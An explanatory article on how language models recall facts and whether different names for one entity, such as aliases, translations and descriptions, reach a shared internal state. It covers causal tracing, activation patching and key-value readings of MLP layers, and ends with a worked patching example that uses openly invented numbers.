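# Do different names for one entity reach the same internal state in a language model? Tests with aliases, paraphrases, translations and descriptions

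## How a language model recalls a fact, and what a patch changes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Given "Pelé was born in", a good model puts most of its probability on the right continuation. The model gets this information from its weights, the numbers set during training, and not from a database. Research on factual recall tries to trace that information through the network as the model runs.

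People and things usually have more than one name. Pelé is also Edson Arantes do Nascimento, and *The New York Times* is also "NYT". Any string that refers to an entity is a surface form of it, and a second name in the same language, such as a birth name, a pseudonym or an abbreviation, is an alias. Researchers don't yet know whether the different surface forms of one entity bring a model to the same internal state, or whether the model stores something closer to a separate entry for each string. Testing this requires knowing where in the network the relevant state is and how to intervene on it.

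### One prompt, seven tokens

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", with "Seattle" as the expected completion. Before the network processes the prompt, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often whole words and sometimes fragments. Slides by Meng and colleagues show the tokens as "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in" and "downtown", so the last token of the name is "le", a fragment that means nothing by itself.

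The model turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers (48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in that work) then updates the vectors. Each layer adds two contributions to the vector at each position:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $m$ are what the layer's attention and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) add to it. Because layers add to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, every position carries a running total that each later component reads from and adds to. This total is usually called the residual stream, and this view is associated with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

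Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. Each head gives a weight to the current position and every earlier one, and adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers (its neurons), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. One common interpretation treats the MLP as a memory in which a pattern in the input activates certain neurons, and the second matrix outputs what training has associated with them.

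In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so "le" is the first position where the whole name is available. The vector there cannot depend on the question, "is in downtown", because those words come later. The subject state is the hidden state at the last token of the name, in the early and middle layers. At "downtown", the last token of the prompt, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

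### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find out which of these vectors affect the answer. The procedure runs the same prompt three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and the experimenter stores every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors themselves. The model loses much of what identified the subject and will probably answer wrongly.
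3. The restoration run starts from the same noisy vectors, but at one chosen token and one chosen layer the experimenter puts back the state stored in the clean run. Everything after that point runs freely.

If "Seattle" returns in the last run, that single state was enough to bring it back in spite of the noise everywhere else in the name. The measure is the indirect effect, the gain in the probability of the correct answer $o$:

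$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where the fact is recoverable.

Meng and colleagues did so for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Two sites on the map stood out. The late site, at the last token of the prompt in the last layers, was expected because the prediction is computed from that position. The early site, at the last token of the subject around layer 15, was a new finding. Restoring one vector there raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

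They then separated the two kinds of contribution, restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time because single ones had almost no effect. At the early site the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. At the late site attention mattered more. A further test restored a state at the subject token while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, and states in higher layers kept most of theirs. So the MLPs in between do something to the name that the answer requires, and once they have done it the state no longer needs them. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs take in an encoding of the subject and put out stored properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. (What "an encoding of the subject" amounts to, an entity or a spelling, is exactly what the competing accounts dispute.)

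This 2022 account has weakened somewhat since, and some exceptions were clear from the start. In an appendix, Meng and colleagues show prompts where the decisive token comes before the last token of the name. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the state that matters is the one at "Windows". For Mitsubishi Electric it is the one at "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it is the one at "Madame". In such cases part of the name is enough to suggest the answer, and an experiment restricted to the last token will miss this.

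The noise is another problem, because it probably makes the early site look sharper in the original maps than it is. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) replaced the noise with an ordinary name of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak at the early MLPs was two to five times higher with noise than with the swapped name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network in conditions that never occur with real text, but they do not claim that the earlier results were inflated.

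Meng and colleagues also found this pattern in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports it in LLaMA, but in two small Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers at the last subject token mattered more than the MLPs. Park and Jo (2026) traced a larger Qwen model in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* and found that the MLPs mattered most, followed by early attention. Early attention may combine the tokens of a name. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up from Meng's group, attributes a similar effect in GPT-J to the model recognising a name spread over several tokens.

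In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) traced fact recall in three multilingual models. EuroLLM and mT5 have the early MLP site, which in mT5 spans all the layers that encode the input. XGLM lacks it, even for English prompts. In all three models, both MLPs and attention matter at the late site. The early site is common but not universal, so researchers should check for it in their model before running a test that relies on it.

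### From the name to the answer

Causal tracing locates states that can restore an answer, but it does not follow the information from one state to the next. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced that flow in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their three-step account remains the usual reference point.

The model first enriches its representation of the subject. Geva and colleagues projected the hidden state at the last subject token onto the vocabulary, as if it were the model's final output, and looked at the highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man" these included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger, armor and Stark. They then compared the top 50 words with words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. The overlap rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the overlap for the raw token vectors. Switching off ten early MLP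 layers at that position cut the overlap by about 88%, whereas switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the projection is only an approximation, and a rough one in the early layers, but the difference between MLPs and attention is large.

In the second step, information flows to the last token. The evidence comes from attention knockout, which blocks the last position from attending to chosen tokens over a window of layers. Blocking the non-subject words, which express the relation (such as "is in downtown"), lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60%, but this drop came from blocking at higher layers, so information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

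In the third step, extraction, attention heads at the last token pick the wanted attribute out of the enriched subject state. In 68.2% of the queries to GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer made an update whose top word was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject state, so the heads select it from among many other associations rather than copying the most prominent word.

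Later work supports this general account but revises some details. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, confirmed the order of arrival in four newer models, where the relation began to control the output 10 to 16 layers before the entity did. Fierro and colleagues found that in XGLM and EuroLLM, MLPs do much of the extraction for most languages other than English. Enrichment also seems to involve more than a single lookup. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that must process an entity before the model can answer. For most facts, the set contained several layers with gaps between them, and when the search could include deeper layers, it usually found another set that also worked.

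### Copying a state from one prompt to another

Restoring a clean state in a corrupted run is one case of a more general operation, activation patching: copy a hidden state from one run into another and watch the output. Call the prompt that supplies the state the source prompt, $S$, and the prompt that receives it the target prompt, $T$. Then

$$h_{j}^{(\ell^*)}(T) \leftarrow h_{i}^{(\ell)}(S)$$

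means that the state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ of the source replaces the state at position $j$ and layer $\ell^*$ of the target, after which the model finishes processing the target. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, give a broader version that allows a transformation of the vector on the way, or even a different model to receive it. Causal tracing is the case where source and target are the same sentence, the target has noise on its subject, and positions and layers match.

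For example, a patch can copy the state at the last token of the name from the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" into the target prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the copied vector carried enough information about the Eiffel Tower to change the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching from the clean prompt into the corrupted one shows which states are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching in the other direction shows which are necessary to maintain it.

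Such a patch replaces one vector. Higher layers at that position build on the new vector, and later positions can attend to it in those layers. Nothing in the layers below changes, and the other tokens of "Colosseum" keep their own states at the patched layer. The words after the name may also have already picked up information about the Colosseum in lower layers. A patch can therefore fail because the copied state lacked the information, or only because it was inserted too late.

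A successful patch can also be ambiguous because, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the layers after it keep computing and can add information that the copied vector did not contain. The result depends heavily on the layer. When Agarwal swapped the state at the entity's token between prompts such as "capital of France" and "capital of Japan", the answer followed the swap 90–100% of the time in early and middle layers but only 2–4% of the time in late ones, after the information had moved to the last token. In the very lowest layers, though, copying the state of a one-token name is almost the same as typing the other word, because the model has yet to enrich the name. A patch that works there is weak evidence about how the model interprets the name, and choosing controls for this is a large part of designing a good test.

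Even one name produces different states in different contexts. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used prompts that begin with a year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They copied the state at the last subject token from a source prompt into a target prompt that differed only in the year. In all four models tested, the patch raised the score of the answer that was right for the source's year, lowered the score of the target's own answer, and left the scores of answers for other years almost unchanged. A generic "year" component, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. It is therefore reasonable to require that the states for "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" agree in whatever later layers use to answer, but not that they be numerically identical.

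None of the experiments so far tests whether another name for the same entity would produce a subject state that works as well. Causal tracing restores a state that comes from the same name the noise damaged. Zhang and Nanda substitute the name of a different entity, and Niwa and colleagues vary the year but keep the name. These experiments give good evidence about where the subject state matters, but testing another name for the same entity requires a source prompt that contains it.

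## An abstract entity state or a lookup keyed on tokens

Researchers have two main accounts of the subject state. In the abstract-state account, it represents the entity itself, so "NYT" and "The New York Times" lead to the same state, or at least to states that agree in everything later layers use. In the token-keyed lookup account, early layers match a specific string of tokens and write out whatever training stored for that string, so two names for one newspaper could have unrelated entries. Correct answers can't distinguish between these accounts, because a model that gives the right home city for the newspaper under both names may have stored the fact twice.

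### The case for an abstract state

The best general argument for an abstract state is economy. Suppose an entity has $m$ names and the model knows $R$ facts about it, each with an answer drawn from $N$ possibilities. Specifying one answer takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so a model that keeps a full set of facts for every name needs

$$mR\log_2 N$$

bits. A model that stores the facts once needs $R\log_2 N$ bits for them, plus a pointer from each name to the entity. If there are also about $N$ entities to point to, each pointer costs another $\log_2 N$ bits, and the total is

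$$(m+R)\log_2 N.$$

For four names and fifty facts, a shared entity state needs 54 units of storage, one for each name and each fact. A lookup keyed on tokens needs 200 because it stores every fact under every name. Both models also have to recognise the four strings, which takes about the same capacity in each.

Sharing a state across names should also help the model learn. If it learns from text about "NYT" that the paper has a new editor, it could use that fact under the full name without seeing it again. Text about the newspaper also continues in much the same way whichever name is used, so next-token prediction gives the model some reward for treating the names alike. Still, training does not directly minimise storage. Hochman and colleagues usually found more than one set of layers that could support the same fact, which suggests that training leaves a good deal of redundancy.

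*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) states the account most directly. It looks for entity cells, which are single MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to mentions of one entity. (The title alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.) In Qwen2.5-7B, Yona and colleagues often find the same cell under aliases, acronyms, misspellings and translations. They take this to suggest that the cells encode "canonical entity identity rather than surface token patterns". They propose that the cells work like a vocabulary of entities, where each cell steers the model toward a state for its entity and other circuits hold the facts. This is very close to the pointer in the storage argument. But they don't offer it as a full account of recall. They chose 200 popular entities, the effects are not universal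 even among those, and the evidence is weaker in other model families.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, defend a similar view about words in different languages. They ask whether the state for a concept $C$ in a language $\ell$ could have the form

$$z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell,$$

where $z_C$ carries the concept, $z_\ell$ carries the language, and the two lie in separate, orthogonal subspaces. If so, one can change while the other stays fixed. The rival hypothesis is that concept and language are always entangled, so that no such split exists. An economy argument applies here as well. With independent parts, a model needs one decoding circuit for each output language. With entangled ones, it needs a translation circuit for each pair of input and output languages. For ten languages that means 10 circuits against 90.

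Dumas and colleagues favor the view that models represent concept and language independently, mainly because averaging a concept's states over several languages improved translation rather than harming it. They studied simple concepts such as "book" and "lemon", so the result may not carry over to named people and places. Their formula is still useful because it shows that an abstract-state account doesn't require identical vectors. English "book" and German "Buch" can produce quite different states, as long as the difference is in the part that carries the language.

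For facts, the corresponding claim comes from Fierro and colleagues, who call subject enrichment language-independent and the extraction of the answer language-dependent. Their argument rests on function vectors. A function vector is a state, here at the last token of the prompt, that encodes which operation to apply to the subject rather than the answer itself. One formed in an English prompt also works in a prompt in another language, where it acts on the subject as that language names it. If one operation works on both subject states, the states presumably have something in common. This is good evidence, but it is indirect: the experiment moves the operation and leaves the subject state where it was. (Many names are also spelled alike in, say, English and Spanish.)

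### MLPs as key-value memories

The lookup account builds on the reading of the MLP as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer takes a vector $x$ and returns

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i .$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed reading a transformer's MLP layer as a lookup in which each neuron $i$ is one entry, with a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The inner product $x\cdot k_i$ measures how well the input $x$ matches the key. The function $f$ removes or shrinks negative matches, and the result sets how much of $v_i$ the layer adds to the residual stream. Matches in an MLP don't compete for a fixed total, as they do in an earlier design called a neural memory, so many entries can contribute at once. If the tokens of a name are present in $x$ and some keys match them, the corresponding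 values are what the model has stored for that string.

To find out what real keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model, 160 in total. They collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most, and graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. Every neuron had at least one such pattern, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, often just a shared last word. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 up, most patterns were about meaning, such as passages on television shows with no wording in common. Subject enrichment begins in early layers, so if names follow the same trend, the keys that respond to them there probably match spelling more than meaning. This is an extrapolation, because the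 annotators did not study names in particular.

Other results make it unlikely that a layer works like a tidy dictionary. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. For at least 68% of inputs, the layer as a whole favoured a word that no single value favoured. In the lower layers, the values had almost no relation to the word that followed the matching text. Geva and colleagues suggest that these layers may use a different format from the output vocabulary. If so, their method can't show what the values in those layers contain. The key-value reading remains common. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out the same formula and describes the layer as a possible module for retrieving knowledge.

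### How the tokens of a name come together

An MLP processes one position at a time, so a key can match a whole name only after attention has combined information from the name's tokens at one position. Tokens can bear little relation to the meaning of the word or name they form. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and nothing about the musician Neil Young follows from "Neil" and "Young". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that models develop an implicit vocabulary that maps groups of tokens to units of meaning. The model must store this mapping somewhere because it can't derive the meaning from the tokens alone.

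Their evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to identify a token and its neighbours from the hidden state at one position. At the last token of a name, the probes became much worse in the early layers at identifying that token and the ones before it. The same drop appeared at the end of multi-token words, but not at other tokens.

This erasure partly fits both accounts. The model needs the tokens to find the right entry, as a token-keyed lookup requires. But if much of the information about those tokens then disappears from the state, later layers can hardly depend on it. A probe can also fail because the information has moved into a form it can't detect. Feucht and colleagues tested only English text, known entities and two Llama models, so it is unclear what happens with a name the model has little information about.

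Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, separated the step that joins a word's tokens from the step that looks up the whole word. In two-token words, the second token attends strongly to the first in the first two or three layers of Llama2-7B, and this attention then falls by up to 90%. The MLPs begin to supply a representation of the whole word at around layer 3 or 4.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether recall depends on that step. They split country names that are normally single tokens into two pieces each and asked the model for the capitals. It answered 88% correctly. When they cancelled the MLP updates that carried the country's name, which occurred in only about 5% of layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Cancelling the same number of random updates lowered it only to 74%. So the model relies on the retrieved name to find the capital.

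### A lookup table for athletes

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the most explicit version of the lookup account. They studied how Pythia 2.8B maps an athlete's two-token name to the athlete's sport. They reduced the relevant part of the model to a sum of two vectors, one for each name token, followed by five MLP layers. This reduced model gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

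They describe what it computes as a lookup table in which every entry is a logical AND on tokens. "Michael" and "Jordan" together give basketball, and so do "Tim" and "Duncan", but "Michael Duncan" should not. A linear function can't do this, because for any linear $f$

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan}).$$

A neuron that only adds up evidence from the tokens and responds to both players must therefore also respond to at least one of the mixed-up names. The MLPs have to use their nonlinearity to distinguish the names.

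The simplest way would be to have individual neurons compute the AND. A neuron that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{is\_michael} + \text{is\_jordan} - 1),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, is active only when both tokens are present. If such neurons wrote out everything the model knows about Jordan, the same ones should matter for every fact about him. The team checked nine facts, disabling one neuron at a time, and the effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. (The only moderate correlation was between two answers that were both years.) Disrupting the connections between the five layers also made recall worse, although neurons that do the whole job in one step would not need each other's output.

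The team's other hypothesis was hash and lookup. Early layers would scramble each name into a nearly unique code, so that the codes for Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer resemble each other, and later layers would map the codes to facts. This seems partly right, since the MLP outputs typically went 60–70% of the way toward removing the linear structure in the equation above. But with pure scrambling, a linear probe should find nothing about the sport until the lookup begins, and the probe actually got better at predicting the sport fairly steadily across the layers. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown combinations of first and last names, which a pure hash would treat alike. The Google DeepMind team concluded that a mixed version may be true but is extremely hard to falsify.

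So for this task the model acts as a lookup table from tokens to facts, although nobody has found cleanly separated entries in the weights. This fits badly with entity cells, because the nine-fact test is evidence against something close to a single neuron that gives access to everything about Jordan. However, the studies used different models, and Yona and colleagues find much weaker effects outside the Qwen family. The athlete study also used only one name per athlete, so it could not show whether two strings ever lead to the same entry.

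### Dominant, rare and shared names

The storage argument assumed that the model can produce all fifty facts from each of the four names, but real text doesn't pair every fact with every name. Writers nearly always call Pelé "Pelé". His birth name appears mostly in places like the opening line of a biography, close to his date of birth and the name "Pelé". Training on such lines teaches the model what tends to follow the birth name there, but does little to teach it to produce the other facts about him from that name.

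If the model must store fifty facts under the main name and three under the other, separate storage takes 53 units and sharing takes 52 (fifty facts and two pointers), so sharing saves only one unit. The saving should be much larger for a pair like "NYT" and "The New York Times", which are both common in similar contexts.

Rare names raise a different problem, because a lookup table contains only what training put into it. Kaplan and colleagues could not decode 22.6% of multi-token words from any layer of Llama2-7B, and suggest that the model may have no entry for them. A rare alias of a famous person can be missing in the same way. A missing entry is no evidence about whether the existing entries share an output, though it would look like separate storage, because the model would produce a fact when given one name and not the other.

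Homonyms are probably the clearest evidence for a lookup keyed on tokens. Michael Jordan is the name of both a basketball player and a prominent machine-learning researcher. In "Michael Jordan was born in", nothing up to "Jordan" distinguishes the two men, so the model computes the same subject state for both. One could reasonably argue that the state is still abstract because the model settles on the likelier person, or because earlier context ("the statistician Michael Jordan") can change the choice. Even then, without such context the string alone determines the state.

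The list of cells that Yona and colleagues publish has some hints of the same thing. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan, although the last pair could count as one country. In each pair the longer name ends in the shorter one, as expected if the neuron matched the last word. But Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons, so the last word can't be all that matters.

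### Separate keys with a shared output

A model can recognise each string separately and still store the same content for several of them. The table below shows four strings and the vector that early layers might write for each, first with one entry per string and then with one shared entry per entity.

| Token string | Vector written, one entry per string | Vector written, many-to-one |
|---|---|---|
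| "The New York Times" | $u_1$ | $e_{\text{NYT}}$ |
| "NYT" | $u_2$ | $e_{\text{NYT}}$ |
| "Pelé" | $u_3$ | $e_{\text{Pelé}}$ |
| "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" | $u_4$ | $e_{\text{Pelé}}$ |

The last column is many-to-one lookup. The model has to learn each string separately, because nothing in the letters of "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" points to Pelé. But it then writes the same vector for both names, and later layers receive that vector. Such a model uses a lookup to recognise names and produces an abstract state, so the two descriptions are compatible.

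Something like this happens with spelling. Kaplan and colleagues fed single-token words to Llama2-7B in pieces, for example "cats" as "ca" and "ts". At layer 15, in more than 80% of cases, the state at the last piece was closer to the original word's token vector than to any other in the vocabulary. With typos, the figure was about 40%.

Ordinary text gives models practice at recognizing one word from different tokens. Feucht and colleagues note that "Hawaii" is two tokens with a capital letter and four without one, and a model that handles both spellings well must somehow connect them. Aliases are harder because they may not share a spelling, whereas "ca" and "ts" still spell "cats". Kaplan and colleagues call the lexicon "soft", rather than comparing it to a simple dictionary, because the model combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer.

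Even a neuron that responds to every name of an entity is compatible with separate recognition. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the vectors that two names produce at the input of an MLP, each of length one and nearly at right angles to the other. A neuron with the key $k = x_1 + x_2$ gives

$$x_1\cdot k \approx 1 \quad\text{and}\quad x_2\cdot k \approx 1,$$

so it responds to both. In effect, its key holds two rows of the table. This is not far-fetched, given that the neurons in the 2020 study by Geva and colleagues responded to several patterns each. It is also possible that lower layers have already brought the two names into a common form, which the neuron then detects. The input tokens are different, so some part of the network has to do the merging. Recognition can only be shared from a certain layer onward.

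The contents of an entry matter too. In the usual key-value picture, the MLP's weights hold the facts, and the number of parameters grows with the number of facts. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, build MLPs of this kind directly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose an alternative, which they work out for a small transformer that must learn $R$ facts about each of $N$ subjects. There the subject's vector already contains all its answers, added together:

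$$e_s \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r(s),$$

where $a_r(s)$ represents the answer to question $r$ about subject $s$. The MLP only selects the answer that the question calls for. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a vector whose size grows as $R\log N$ is enough. They also froze a trained MLP and gave it suitable vectors for a new set of facts, which it handled without any retraining, so it had learned to select answers and had not memorised particular ones. The scheme doesn't save much storage overall, because it moves the facts from the MLP into the vectors.

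Every subject in their small transformer is a single token with no aliases. They suggest that similar vectors might form in the intermediate layers of real models, especially for names of several tokens. If so, sharing between names could be a matter of degree. A second name would have to lead either to the existing vector or to its own, which might not contain all $R$ answers. For example, the vector for Pelé's birth name might include his birthplace but not his clubs. The model would then give the same answer for both names when asked where he was born, but different answers when asked which clubs he played for.

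### Three questions instead of one

It is easier to test the accounts by asking three narrower questions:

1. Is recognition shared across surface forms? That is, do the same neurons respond to all of an entity's names, and from which layer on?
2. Is the written state shared? After the early layers have processed the names, do their subject states have a common part that sets this entity apart from others?
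3. Do later layers use the shared part, or do they answer from something specific to each name?

The split that Dumas and colleagues use for languages can be adapted to names. Write the subject state as $h = z_e + z_n$, where $z_e$ is common to all names of the entity and $z_n$ depends on the name. When an attention head extracts an answer, it applies a matrix $W$ to this state, so what it passes on is

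$$Wh = Wz_e + Wz_n .$$

If $Wz_n$ is close to zero, the choice of name makes no difference to what this head passes on, however large $z_n$ is. If $Wz_e$ is close to zero, the head doesn't use the shared part, even though it is present, and relies on what the model stored for that string. The overall similarity of two states therefore doesn't determine whether they give the same answer. A high similarity score between the states for "NYT" and "The New York Times" would be evidence that the model writes a shared state for both names, but little evidence that it uses what the states have in common. Whether it does may also depend on the fact being retrieved, because different heads can extract different attributes.

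The abstract-state account requires a shared written state that later layers use. Yona and colleagues argue that recognition is also shared, at the level of a single neuron. In a many-to-one lookup, later layers still use a shared written state, but the model recognizes each string separately. If every string has its own entry, the strings share neither recognition nor a written state, so later layers have nothing common to use. Fierro and colleagues' argument mostly concerns use, since it depends on what a later operation will accept, whereas the athlete study mostly concerns recognition.

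A single model may also mix these arrangements. It could produce the same state for "NYT" and "The New York Times", which appear often in similar sentences in the training data, but keep a separate entry with little information for "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", Pelé's full name.

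## Which experiments can tell the accounts apart

Experiments on the subject state can compare different names for the same entity, or names that share a part but refer to different entities. The first kind uses what *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) calls variability, as with "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" for one rugby team. The second uses what it calls ambiguity, as with "Obama" for Barack or Michelle Obama.

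The table gives the three accounts' predictions for five such experiments. In each, the experimenter copies a subject state into a prompt about somebody else and checks whether the model now gives facts about the entity the state came from.

| Where the state comes from | Abstract state | Token-keyed lookup | Many-to-one lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, new question | Works | Works | Works |
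| Alias | Works for every fact the model knows about the entity | Works only for facts also stored under the alias | Works for every fact if the alias has an entry, otherwise for none |
| Translation | Works, even in another script | Works if the spelling is the same or the fact is also stored under the translated name | Works if the translation has an entry |
| Description without the name | Works once the model has identified the entity | Fails, unless the phrase has its own entry | Fails, unless the phrase is a familiar epithet with an entry |
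| Another entity whose name ends in the same token | Gives only the other entity's facts | Can mix up the two if the lookup mainly matches the last token | Can mix up the two for the same reason |

Testing the same name in a new question does little to tell the accounts apart. A lookup that ignores context writes the same content for "Pelé" in every question, so its output will also work in new ones. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, took subject states from prompts about an unrelated relation. With these states, two 7-billion-parameter models gave the same answer as they did for the typed name 92–97% of the time. This is good evidence that the state can be reused across questions, but all three accounts predict that.

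An alias is a better test, but a successful patch could still mean that the model stored the fact under both names. Translations have the same problem. Descriptions are the best way to separate the abstract-state account from many-to-one lookup, because the model has probably never seen a newly written one.

### A patch from Pelé's birth name

Suppose the target prompt is "Roger Federer was born in the country of", which the model would normally complete with "Switzerland". The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt containing "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", takes the state at the last token of the name in a middle layer, and copies it to the last token of "Federer". If this state has the same effect as the state for "Pelé", the answer should move toward "Brazil".

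A logit is the score a model gives to a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is a convenient measure of the movement:

$$D = \text{logit}(\text{Brazil}) - \text{logit}(\text{Switzerland}).$$

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit differences over probabilities, and they rescale them so that 0 is the unpatched run and 1 is the run with the original name typed in. For aliases, it makes more sense to let 1 stand for a patch from the usual name:

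$$E = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{baseline}}}{D_{\text{canonical-name patch}} - D_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

Even a patch from "Pelé" may have less effect than typing "Pelé", for example because it is applied a few layers too late. Dividing by this patch's effect corrects for that, so $E$ measures how well the alias replaces the usual name. But if the patch from "Pelé" does almost nothing, the denominator is close to zero and $E$ is meaningless.

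The numbers in the next table are invented. The second question is about Federer's sport, and for that question $D$ is the logit of "football" minus the logit of "tennis".

| Name that supplies the state | $D$, birth country | $E$ | $D$, sport | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | −6.0 | 0 | −5.0 | 0 |
| Pelé | 4.0 | 1 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Edson Arantes do Nascimento | 2.0 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
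| Diego Maradona | −3.0 | 0.30 | 4.5 | 0.95 |
| Milton Nascimento | 1.0 | 0.70 | −2.0 | 0.30 |
| Marie Curie | −3.5 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 0.25 |
| Random vector of the same length | −4.0 | 0.20 | −3.0 | 0.20 |

For the alias, the birth-country calculation gives $(2.0 + 6.0)/(4.0 + 6.0) = 0.80$. This value needs to be compared with those from other donors (other sources for the copied state), even though it looks high.

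The state from Marie Curie, an unrelated donor, contains nothing about Brazil or football, and neither does the random vector, yet both score at least 0.20. Both patches remove Federer, which lowers the logit of "Switzerland" and so raises $D$. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that any patch that damages the model can improve a logit difference in this way, and advises checking each answer separately. In this example, the alias therefore has to score above about 0.25, not just above zero.

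Maradona is a same-attribute donor, a different person who played the same sport as Pelé. He scores 0.95 on sport, so a researcher who asked only about sport would conclude that "Diego Maradona" is a better name for Pelé than Pelé's birth name. The birth-country question separates the two. Maradona's low score on that question could just mean that the patch didn't work, so it would help to check that his state raises the logit of "Argentina".

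Milton Nascimento is a Brazilian singer whose name ends in the same tokens as Pelé's birth name. He scores 0.70 on birth country, partly because he is Brazilian, but a model could also guess "Brazil" from the surname alone. The alias's 0.80 on that question is therefore weak evidence. The alias's high score on sport rules out the singer, but many other Brazilian footballers would do well on both questions. City of birth is a better question because Pelé was born in Três Corações, Maradona in Lanús and Milton Nascimento in Rio de Janeiro.

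Such controls matter in practice. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave small models descriptions of everyday objects and copied the resulting states into a prompt that asks for the object's name. The comparison runs used states from unrelated objects, states from a closely related object, or random vectors scaled to the length of the real state. Three quarters of the way through Phi-3-mini, states from an object's own description made its name about three times as probable as states from unrelated objects did, but only about 3% more probable than states from the closely related object did, which was not a statistically significant difference. By that depth, the copied states seem to have carried the object's category more than its identity.

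The entity in the target prompt matters too, because a patch can only reveal information that differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of prompts about which country Angela Merkel or Joe Biden leads. Patching between these prompts can find the parts of the model that distinguish the two people, but not the parts that represent the fact that each is a political leader. Similarly, if the target prompt named Maradona instead of Federer, a patch from Pelé would show nothing about sport. The answers should also begin with different tokens if the experimenter scores only the first token, and Dumas and colleagues ensured this in their translation experiments.

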